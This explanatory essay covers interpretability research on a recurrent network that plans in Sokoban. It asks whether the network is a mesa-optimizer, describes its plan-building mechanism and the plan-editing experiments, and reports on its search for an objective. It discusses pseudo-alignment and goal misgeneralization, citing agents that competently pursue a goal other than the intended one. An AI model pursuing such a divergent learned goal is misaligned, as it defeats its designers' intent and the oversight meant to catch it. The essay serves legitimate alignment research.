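# What planning in a Sokoban-playing neural network shows about mesa-optimization and AI alignment

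## The Sokoban agent and the idea of a learned optimizer

Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well by some measure, such as a reward. The network may do this by following rules of thumb, or it may learn to run a search of its own, working through possible courses of action and picking one that does well by an objective represented inside the network. In AI safety, the second case is called mesa-optimization. The designers don't specify the inner objective, and it may differ from the reward. The worry is that such a system could behave as its designers hoped during training and then competently pursue something else once circumstances change.

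One of the few concrete candidates for a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its designers trained it by reward and gave it no planning procedure, yet it behaves as though it plans. The questions are whether ordinary reward training can produce a network that plans toward an objective of its own, and whether this agent is an example. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk on work then in progress at the research organization FAR.AI, Garriga-Alonso gave these reasons for studying the agent: there was very little empirical work on mesa-optimizers, the goals of language models seemed hard to probe, and this agent did better when it had more time before its first move.

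### The game and the reward

In Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper"), the player walks around a grid of floor and wall squares and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box moves it one square forward. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and the level is lost if that corner is not a target. A push that looks like progress can ruin the level many moves later. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

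The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated at DeepMind for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board, with an outer ring of wall that leaves an 8×8 playable area. The "unfiltered" levels are the easiest on average, and about 900,000 of them are used for training. The "medium" levels are ones that a smaller trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" levels are more difficult still.

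The reward scheme goes back to Racanière, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent loses 0.1 points at every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The charge per step rewards speed. The penalty for taking a box off stops the agent from collecting points by pushing the same box on and off forever. A level that takes 30 moves, the median for the unfiltered training levels, therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points if no box ever leaves its target. (The appendix to the 2019 paper gives the step cost as 0.01; the later replication at FAR.AI used 0.1.)

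### A network with no planner built in

Earlier systems for puzzles like Sokoban usually had planning built in. Some learned a model of the environment and ran a tree search on it, and others had an architecture in the shape of a search tree. Guez and colleagues left out both and used model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a network by reward alone. They didn't give the network the rules of the game, a simulator, or a routine for trying out moves before making them. The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. When a move turns out better than the estimate, training makes it more likely in similar positions.

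*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as lacking an *explicit* world model. DeepMind's MuZero has one and uses it to run a tree search before each move. "Model-free" describes what the designers put in and leaves open what training may build in the network's weights.

The architecture is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every square of a grid, an LSTM carries a memory from one step to the next, and a ConvLSTM does both. Most later research is on DRC(3,3), which has three ConvLSTM layers and runs them all three times before each move, making nine layers of computation per move. Its memory persists between moves, so the network can continue an unfinished computation after it moves. It has 1.29 million parameters, which are the numbers that training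 adjusts.

Activations are the numbers a network computes from a particular input, while its parameters stay fixed once training ends. The DRC's activations are arranged in channels. Each channel has one value for each square of the board, and each layer's hidden state has 32 channels. A researcher can therefore look up a channel's value at the square where a box stands, which makes it easier than in most networks to match activations to parts of the problem.

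Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the network from scratch for two billion steps and released it. It solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 42.8% of hard ones. A ResNet, a network without memory between moves, solved 97.9% and 26.2% with more than twice as many parameters.

### Thinking steps and pacing

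Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach. They studied what the agent did, not what went on inside the network, and looked for three abilities that a planner should have: coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. The agent coped well with unfamiliar situations. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. To test learning from little data, they trained agents on 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) then did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had practised, compared with 33.5 points worse for a smaller version.

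That third sign has drawn the most attention since. A thinking step is a time step in which the agent receives the same observation again while the experimenters discard the move it chooses. The board stays the same while the network's memory updates. When Guez and colleagues inserted up to ten such steps at the start of a level, the agent's solve rate on medium levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

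In the replication, the solve rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3% with six thinking steps, and more than six brought no further improvement. With the six extra steps, the agent newly solved 6.87% of all levels but failed another 2.23% that it had solved without them. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

The gains seem to come from less greedy play. On the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without them, and the fourth earlier. In one example, the agent without thinking steps immediately pushed a box aside, and by the time it came back, another box could no longer reach its target. With six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in a workable order.

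The replication also found that early in a level the agent often walks in a circle, touching no box and returning to where it was, though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Nobody had directly trained it to do this. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing, and suspected that it gives the agent more time to compute. Most of the circles begin within the first five steps, and giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminates about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent played exactly as before for at least 30 further steps on at least 60% of levels.

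To test whether the agent does anything useful while it circles, the researchers tracked how its plan changed. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. This probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would later push a box off each square. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, rose by 0.96 points per step while the agent circled and by 0.60 points at comparable moments when it did not. An appendix to the Sokoban paper gives 1.40 and 0.84, nearly the same ratio. The plan therefore improves faster while the agent circles, but this may be because the agent circles on levels where its plan starts out worse and has more room to improve.

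In a further test, the team retrained the agent with a no-op available, a move that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than an ordinary step. No-ops replaced many of the circling steps. This is fairly good evidence that the agent benefits from the extra time rather than the movement. If circling had no benefit, the agent would have scored better by dropping the idle steps than by replacing them with no-ops.

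*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent to people who pace when deep in thought. The comparison has limits, because the network does not appear to keep track of its own pacing. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a circle scored an F1 of only 31%. If delaying before hard levels raises the score, training could reinforce the delay without the network representing why it helps.

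### What makes a system an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the mesa-optimization framework in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but they don't count it as an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

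Most trained networks, on this view, resemble the bottle cap. The training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through possible parameter settings; Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses the base objective. For the Sokoban agent the base objective is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the network that comes out of training is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. In symbols, training picks the parameters θ by

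θ\* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> E[O<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)], where π<sub>θ</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[O<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ)].

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the network's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The base objective scores only this policy. The mesa-objective is inside the network, and training affects it only through the behavior it produces, so any mesa-objective that produces good behavior on the training levels satisfies the base objective.

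Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, while outer alignment is whether the base objective captures what the designers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching doors, but the objective "reach something red" would have earned the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the door or, just as skilfully, for the red objects. They call the second outcome pseudo-alignment because the two objectives agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations is also called goal misgeneralization, whether or not the system contains a search.

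"Risks from Learned Optimization" also separates the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue. Formally, the behavioral objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from behavior, would recover. Everything has a behavioral objective of some sort, even a bottle cap, which has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective.

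Why would training ever favor a mesa-optimizer? Part of the answer is variety, and a toy model in the 2019 paper makes the point. Suppose training has a total of P units of optimization to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x units of optimization for itself in every situation, and spread the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

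(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P = 1,000 and it takes 400 units to build a search that adds 10 units in each situation, whether the search helps depends on the number of situations. With 10 situations, each gets 70 units with the search (600/10 + 10) and 100 without it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10.6 units with the search (600/1,000 + 10) and only 1 without it. Sokoban levels have a lot in common, so 900,000 levels count as fewer than 900,000 separate situations, but their variety still favors search. Hubinger and colleagues also expected recurrent networks to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because they can store intermediate results and continue a computation over several steps. The DRC agent has a varied task and memory, and it has no built-in search that would make a learned one unnecessary.

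All this makes the agent a good candidate for a learned optimizer, but does not establish that it is one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its input-output behavior. Guez and colleagues had taken the opposite view a few months earlier. They considered a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and saw little reason to deny that it plans. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, that network's behavior would not settle whether it is an optimizer, because two networks could choose identical moves while only one of them searched.

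The evidence from thinking steps has the same gap. Extra time might let the agent compare plans, but it might instead let the agent refine its representation of the board, much as a deeper network would, and then apply learned rules. Bush and colleagues accept that the agent's behavior doesn't show which explanation is right, so they examined the network's internals.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it, a limit that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both stress. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing its activations or weights and seeing whether its behavior changes as their hypothesis predicts. Using both probes and interventions, researchers have found plans inside the DRC agent. In *Path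 Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered the algorithm that builds these plans, which extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

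## Whether the agent fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer

The definition from Hubinger and colleagues requires a space of options, a search through it, and an explicitly represented objective. A network could have a space of options without searching it or explicitly representing an objective. It might also use learned rules to go straight from the board to a single plan, leaving it no options to search.

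Bush and colleagues use a looser standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Earlier definitions required the agent to consult an explicit world model, but this one lets it predict consequences by any means. It doesn't require an internal objective either. An agent that gives up a route because a wall blocks it has evaluated a plan in this sense, even if nothing in the network represents what a good outcome would be. An agent can therefore plan by this standard without being a mesa-optimizer.

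Their probes and interventions give strong evidence that the agent forms plans and that these plans guide its actions. For evaluation, they mostly give examples. In one level, the plan their probe decodes first follows a shorter route that turns out to be infeasible, then changes to a longer one. In another, the plan switches a box to a different target. This looks like evaluation, but the examples don't show what made the plans change. Finding that out required working out the mechanism.

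### How the network builds a plan

In *Interpreting learned search*, the preprint of the *Path Channels* paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand and labeled 59 of them path channels. A path channel's activity at a square marks the direction in which a box or the agent will move from that square, so a route appears as a chain of neighboring squares, each pointing to the next. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark where the targets are, eight carry the next move to the output, and 21 have no clear meaning.

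Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate channels for the near and distant future. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover the forty after that. After the first box has passed, the later move transfers from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

In the simplest illustration, a box can reach a target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. The network's first layers, which read the board, start both routes at once by activating path channels on squares leading away from the box and on squares leading into the target.

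The routes then grow from both ends. Some of the network's kernels, which are small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbors, copy activity one square further in the same direction. These kernels have forward and backward versions, so a path can extend from the box and from the target. Other kernels produce turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The kernels that continue a path straight have larger weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Negative signals at walls and targets cancel activity that would otherwise spread past them.

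At the box's own square, the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active, but the box can only go one way. The kernels connecting these channels make each direction reinforce itself and inhibit the others, so a small difference in activity quickly grows. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. "Down" dominates by the second time step because its self-reinforcing weight is slightly larger. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

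Both of those routes work, so the researchers tested what happens when one fails. They built a 20×20 level in which the path growing back from the target reaches a junction, continues straight, hits a wall, turns, and hits another wall. The wall produces strong negative activation, and the kernels that extend a path also spread negative values along it. These values travel back toward the junction and weaken the failed route until the other direction can take over. The new path then joins the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the failed route and planned a path through the wall.

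They repeated this test on 512 levels. They picked out moments when the activation of a planned move fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighboring square had turned negative. If the negative value causes the fall, making it positive should prevent it. This prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, so backtracking accounts for about half of the tested cases involving moves in the near future. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions. They expect that filtering out those cases would raise the figure, which is plausible, but they didn't do the filtering.

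In another experiment, the researchers tested where the network keeps its plan between moves. They wiped the memory of chosen channels by replacing their contents with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still do short computations but couldn't carry anything over from earlier in the level.

| Channels whose memory the researchers wiped | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
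|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

Because the path channels outnumber the rest, the last row compares equal numbers of each. Wiping path channels still does about four times as much damage. The 10.5% also shows that the other channels contribute to the agent's performance. Some of the unlabeled ones seem useful on harder levels, but the researchers can't yet say what they compute.

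### The three conditions applied

The agent clearly has a space of options, but the options are routes for single boxes, not solutions to the whole level. A conventional planner represents the whole board and works out what it would look like after each move. The DRC has no such unified representation and considers each box separately. This is a limitation because much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in one another's way. Thinking steps seemed to help mainly with the order of the boxes, but Taufeeque and colleagues explain the agent's route-finding much better than its choice of which box to push first, and they say they can't explain how it switches between boxes.

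The network starts several routes, extends them, abandons those that fail and selects among the rest, which is most of what "search" ordinarily means. It does this everywhere on the board at once, but that alone would be an odd reason to deny that it is search. The selection is unusual because it is local. Directions compete at individual squares, and no part of the network compares one complete route with another. But the extension kernels carry positive and negative activity along the whole length of a path, so a dead end far away can change which direction wins at the box.

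The objective is the weakest part of the case for calling the agent a mesa-optimizer. A textbook planner has a function that takes a position or a plan and returns a score. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activation strength plays this role in the DRC, because the same numbers that represent a route also determine whether the network keeps it. But a route's strength depends partly on factors that have little to do with its quality, such as the weight that made "down" beat "right". Activation strength also doesn't reflect the penalty for each step, which is part of the reward.

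A value function also differs from an objective. It estimates how well things will go from a given point, while an objective determines what counts as going well. The nearest thing to an objective in the DRC is something like "connect each box to a target". The network has channels that mark the targets, but the preference for reaching them is spread across the weights that start paths at targets and the signals that stop paths there. Whether that counts as "explicitly represented" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. Hubinger and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one.

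The agent is a mesa-optimizer with a narrow range if the definition is read generously, but on a strict reading it is only a learned planner whose objective nobody has yet located. The difference matters for safety because the worry was about coherent but unsafe objectives, and search was supposed to be a sign of them. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues said they were assuming that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they also said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

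### Why the researchers' verdict changed

The team at FAR.AI has given different answers about whether the agent performs search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024), a revised and retitled version of the replication study, defines search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. It concludes, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this.

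That conclusion rests on two failed attempts to find signs of search. In the first, the researchers trained a probe to read the network's estimate of future reward from the activations at each square, and looked for places where it gave different values to different plans. The probe explained between 41% and 79% of the variation in the estimate, depending on the layer, but they saw no such pattern. A probe with access to the whole board explained more than 97%, probably because it was in effect counting the squares the agent would step on.

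The second attempt compared the agent with A\*, a standard search algorithm. If the agent searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A\* examined more positions. The relationship was weak at best. But as the researchers noted, the agent might be searching with different rules of thumb about where to look, so this result is weak evidence about whether it searches.

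The main change after the 2024 study was the method. That study relied on probes, and its main probe, trained on what the agent eventually did, assigned only one direction to each square, so it was badly suited to showing two rival routes at once. By reading the channels and weights directly, researchers later found both the rival routes and the mechanism that chooses between them. The 2024 study had reported no evidence of either. The researchers still did not find a separate value for each plan, but they proposed that the plan's activations serve as its value.

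The later paper is much more confident. It says that the work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". Taufeeque and colleagues had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box* in 2024, before anyone had worked out the mechanism, so this wasn't a simple change of mind. Some qualifications also remain. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk on the results, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer but say that they can identify only "sort of a value function". The preprint's title mentioned "learned search" and a "value function", but the title of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 refers to "a mechanistic description of planning". This is only a faint sign of caution, since titles change for many reasons.

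### Two neighboring cases

A simpler network shows how much the answer depends on how strictly one applies the definition. In early 2023, before the Sokoban work, a researcher at FAR.AI trained a recurrent network on 9×9 mazes and examined how it solved a 33×33 one. The network learned from mazes with the correct path marked, so it received no reward and took no actions. It seems to work by filling in dead ends. It gives the start and the goal positive values and the dead ends negative ones, then spreads these values along the corridors. A junction gets a value once all but one of its branches have one. It becomes negative if those branches are all negative and positive if one of them is positive. The squares not marked negative at the end form the path.

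The researcher judged the maze network to be technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points in a maze, but of little use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue so few goals. It closely resembles the Sokoban agent, since both spread positive and negative numbers from square to square. But these mazes have exactly one path between any two points, so the maze network only has to rule out wrong paths, whereas the Sokoban agent sometimes has to choose between workable ones. That is why the level with two good routes is better evidence of optimization than the level with the dead end.

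Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can fit a linear rule to example inputs and outputs as it runs, and so minimizes the error of that fit. If they are right, its objective is a standard formula for prediction error. But the options it chooses among are settings of a linear rule, not actions in an environment. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "hardly agentic behavior", which is why they claim to have found an *agentic* mesa-optimizer, not the first mesa-optimizer of any kind. The Sokoban agent is closer to the kind of system the safety argument is about, though its objective is much harder to state.

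### When training produces such a network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, but the DRC agent already existed. If it counts as a mesa-optimizer, even if only in the generous sense, they were wrong about the scale required, because a very small network was enough.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* holds up better on the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers. It argues that training on a task like tic-tac-toe does not favor search, because a few simple rules play the game perfectly. Sokoban has traps and varied levels, so a few simple rules are not enough. The paper also argues that pressure toward simple solutions would favor search, since a general method for finding paths takes less space to specify than a long list of turns. It names weight-sharing, the use of the same parameters in many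 places, as one source of this pressure. In the DRC, a kernel that learns to extend a path at one square can extend it at every other.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" expresses uncertainty about whether training could reach a search algorithm at all. Training improves a network in small steps, and a search might bring no benefit until most of its parts were in place. The DRC's algorithm may have been easy to reach because its parts are useful on their own. For example, a kernel that lengthens a path by one square plausibly helps even if nothing yet chooses between paths.

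Whatever the reason, the structure appears early. Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of the network from throughout its training and measured the average weight connecting each direction's channel to itself (*s*) and to the channels for other directions (*c*). They combined the two into an index:

(*s* − *c*) / (|*s*| + |*c*|).

The index is +1 when directions reinforce themselves (*s* is positive) and inhibit one another (*c* is negative), and −1 when the opposite holds. It stayed near −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through the 2 billion steps of training. The index equals +1 however small these effects are, so this shows only when the pattern began. The weights kept growing long afterwards.

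The agent's behavior develops on a similar timetable. In the replication, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. Bush and colleagues trained their own agent and saved a copy after every million steps up to 50 million. The better a probe could read the plan in a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given five thinking steps. Both measures would tend to rise during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the plans produce the benefit, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

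The result seems to hold across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points and used an automated method to label their channels. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The automated labeling was imperfect, with an F1 of 73.7% against the researchers' hand-assigned labels on the original network.

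The evidence is less certain for other architectures. DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move, also forms plans that improve with thinking steps, though they are less accurate about the distant future. A network with memory can therefore plan without repeating its computation several times within a move. The evidence is weaker for the ResNet, which has no memory. A probe that reads all its layers predicts future box movements about as well as the DRC's probe does, with an F1 of 84.5%. But the ResNet computes its plan afresh at every move, and the plan doesn't improve as the level goes on, so it may hold a plan without having searched for one. Taufeeque and colleagues, who reverse-engineered only the DRC, warn that other architectures may learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC agent that plays a small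 version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

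## Editing the agent's plans and looking for its goal

An overseer might want to read or change an agent's next action, the plan behind that action, or the objective the agent uses to choose among plans. In the DRC agent, the next action is the easiest to control. The network has one channel per direction that activates across the whole board just before the agent moves, and when Taufeeque and colleagues rewrote these channels, the agent made a different move 99.7% of the time. But controlling one step reveals little about where the agent is heading. Plans are harder to change, though researchers can do it fairly reliably. Nobody has yet found an objective in the network that they could edit in the same way.

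### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the agent will later step onto a given square, and from which direction. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for the square. Probes that read the board itself did far worse, so the network, rather than the probe, must be computing most of the answer. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which Bush and colleagues treat as the agent's plan.

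A trained probe can also be used for editing. It has learned a vector of 32 weights, *w*, for each possible answer, and adding that vector to a square's activations, *g*, pushes the network toward representing that answer:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*.

To test such edits, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent walks the route, and in others it pushes a box along it. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction to the square where the long route begins. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

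| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vector | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, probe vector | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between vectors. Simply disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the other one. The box result is therefore much more convincing in the third layer than in the first.

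These edits changed more than the next move. The researchers put a direction on only one square of the long route, but in their examples the plan the probe decoded afterwards followed the rest of that route too.

Another of their experiments shows this more clearly. It used 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. Without thinking steps, the agent failed all 200 levels. The researchers then edited the second layer to mark the corridor's mouth as a square that the agent would later walk onto. They changed nothing at the near box, but the agent now often pushed it out of the way and solved the level. Editing a later step had changed an earlier one, as one would expect if the network was using the edited activations to plan.

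Handmade levels with two clear routes are an easy test. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues made edits throughout ordinary play on the hard Boxoban levels, changing the planned direction at the square where a box or the agent stood. Their box-direction edits produced the requested move 49.3% of the time. Some edits seem to have failed because the requested push would have made the level unsolvable, for example by trapping a box against a wall. They therefore also used a looser measure, trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. The later *Path Channels* paper edited the path channels directly instead of using probes, and also counted any alternative move as a success.

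| What the researchers edited | Requested change worked | Any alternative worked |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions, using a probe | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using a probe | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move, using a probe | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill, using a probe | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Box path channels, directly | not reported | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels, directly | not reported | 53.2% |

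These figures can't be compared directly with those of Bush and colleagues, who counted whole levels solved by a particular route. They also trained a different network, for an eighth as many steps and on a symbolic version of the board instead of small images.

The next target is the closest thing in the table to a goal, since it is what the agent is trying to reach at that moment. Editing it rarely worked. Its probe was also the least accurate of the four, with an F1 of 54.3%, so the network may represent the next target in a form that this probe missed.

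When the researchers stopped editing the agent's plan, it usually found a better one and followed that instead. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps, and on the fifth the agent switched to a simpler path. A brief edit could determine which route the agent took only when two routes were equally good. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the edits may not last because they change only one square, leaving activations elsewhere that contradict the new plan. The edits did not change what makes the network prefer one plan to another, so an overseer who corrected a bad plan this way might have to keep correcting it.

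### Why an accurate probe can be a poor tool for editing

For boxes, editing the path channels directly worked only slightly better than using the probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The 53.2% is probably too low, because these channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the tests included moments when it was. The comparison is also rough, since the probe tests used hard levels and the channel tests apparently used medium ones.

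Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes being trained only to predict well. A probe may therefore give weight to a channel that rises and falls with the plan but has no effect on the agent's moves. An edit based on the probe then changes channels that don't matter and may change those that do by too little. The probe for the agent's directions had an F1 of 72.3%, yet edits based on it produced the requested move only 7.1% of the time, so an overseer could use such a probe to monitor the agent but not to steer it.

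### Looking for the objective

The 2024 study looked for a separate value for each plan and found none. Finding one might still not have revealed the agent's objective, because the researchers trained the probe to match the output of the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. The actor, which chooses the moves, can learn a different goal from the critic. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained to fetch a coin in a video game and found that its actor had learned to move right while its critic had learned to value a particular location.

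The *Path Channels* paper tested which plan the DRC chooses when it has two workable ones. In the test level, a box could reach a target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. Before the network started, the researchers wrote both paths into its hidden state, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had arrived with stronger activation. When the test was repeated with three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short path. One more missing square was enough to reverse the choice, so the network has no fixed preference for the longer path.

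The reward clearly favors the short path. Suppose that this is the last box, so that placing it earns 1 point and finishing the level earns 10, and that each square takes one move. At 0.1 points per move, the two paths earn

11 − 0.7 = 10.3 points (short) and 11 − 1.3 = 9.7 points (long).

Training also multiplied later rewards by 0.97 for each step of delay, which makes the totals about 8.5 and 6.5. The actual totals would depend on how far the agent has to walk around the box at each turn, but six extra pushes noticeably reduce the reward.

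Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the value encoded in the path channels does not include path length. The agent normally takes short routes because paths grow only a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects first and suppresses the alternatives. In their view, the network's learned value differs from the training reward, though in a benign way. The critic's estimate does seem to reflect path length, but it is an output that the architecture does not feed back into the planning.

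The result can also be read as a bias in the search rather than a different objective. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. It finds a shortest path through a maze without comparing the lengths of finished paths, because the shortest path reaches the exit first. If someone gave it a half-finished search in which a longer path was nearer completion, it could return the longer one. Few people would conclude that the algorithm had a different goal. It favors short paths because of the order in which it explores, and the DRC may do so because of the speed at which its paths grow.

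The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, because both predict the same choices. The search-bias reading seems more cautious, since the evidence is a single level and a hidden state that the researchers wrote themselves. But the missing step cost could still matter, because if the preference for short routes depends on how fast paths grow, further training or an edit that changed their growth could change which routes the agent takes without changing anything that looked like a goal.

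### Wrong goals and failed plans

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" only when a competent agent earns little of the intended reward, so the longer-path result doesn't qualify, because the box still reaches its target. Their best-known example is the coin-fetching agent in the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

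Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal when it is capable of the intended task in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal, whether or not it represents that goal internally. One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully while losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability.

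Goal misgeneralization could occur in a DRC agent whether or not the agent is a mesa-optimizer, but nobody has shown that it does. It is unlikely to appear in standard Sokoban levels, because the squares marked as targets are always the ones that earn the reward. A proper test would have to separate the two, perhaps by training the agent on levels whose targets all lie on one side of the board and then testing it on levels where they lie elsewhere.

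The researchers would also have to show that a failing agent was competently pursuing a different goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for other agents by scoring them on the suspected wrong goal, which was not used in their training. If an agent scores badly on the intended reward but well on the suspected goal, its failure is not due to a lack of skill.

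The DRC's known failures on large boards seem to be failures of capability. The network's output layers accept only boards of the size it trained on, so the 2024 study replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the activations. The agent could then play some larger levels. But in a simple zigzag level, where it must push boxes through a series of long lanes, it succeeded only on boards up to 15×15. On larger boards, it got boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the way, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

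The later paper found the cause in the path channels, where activity fades as a path gets longer. On a 40×40 board, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. Stronger weights sustain long plans, but weights that are too strong prevent the network from abandoning a bad path.

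The agent might count as capable on these larger boards under one part of Shah and colleagues' definition, by which a system is capable of a task if it needs only quick tuning to do it well. Scaling one group of weights is arguably quick tuning. But the agent's behavior before the change didn't fit any other goal, because it pushed boxes toward the targets until its plan failed.

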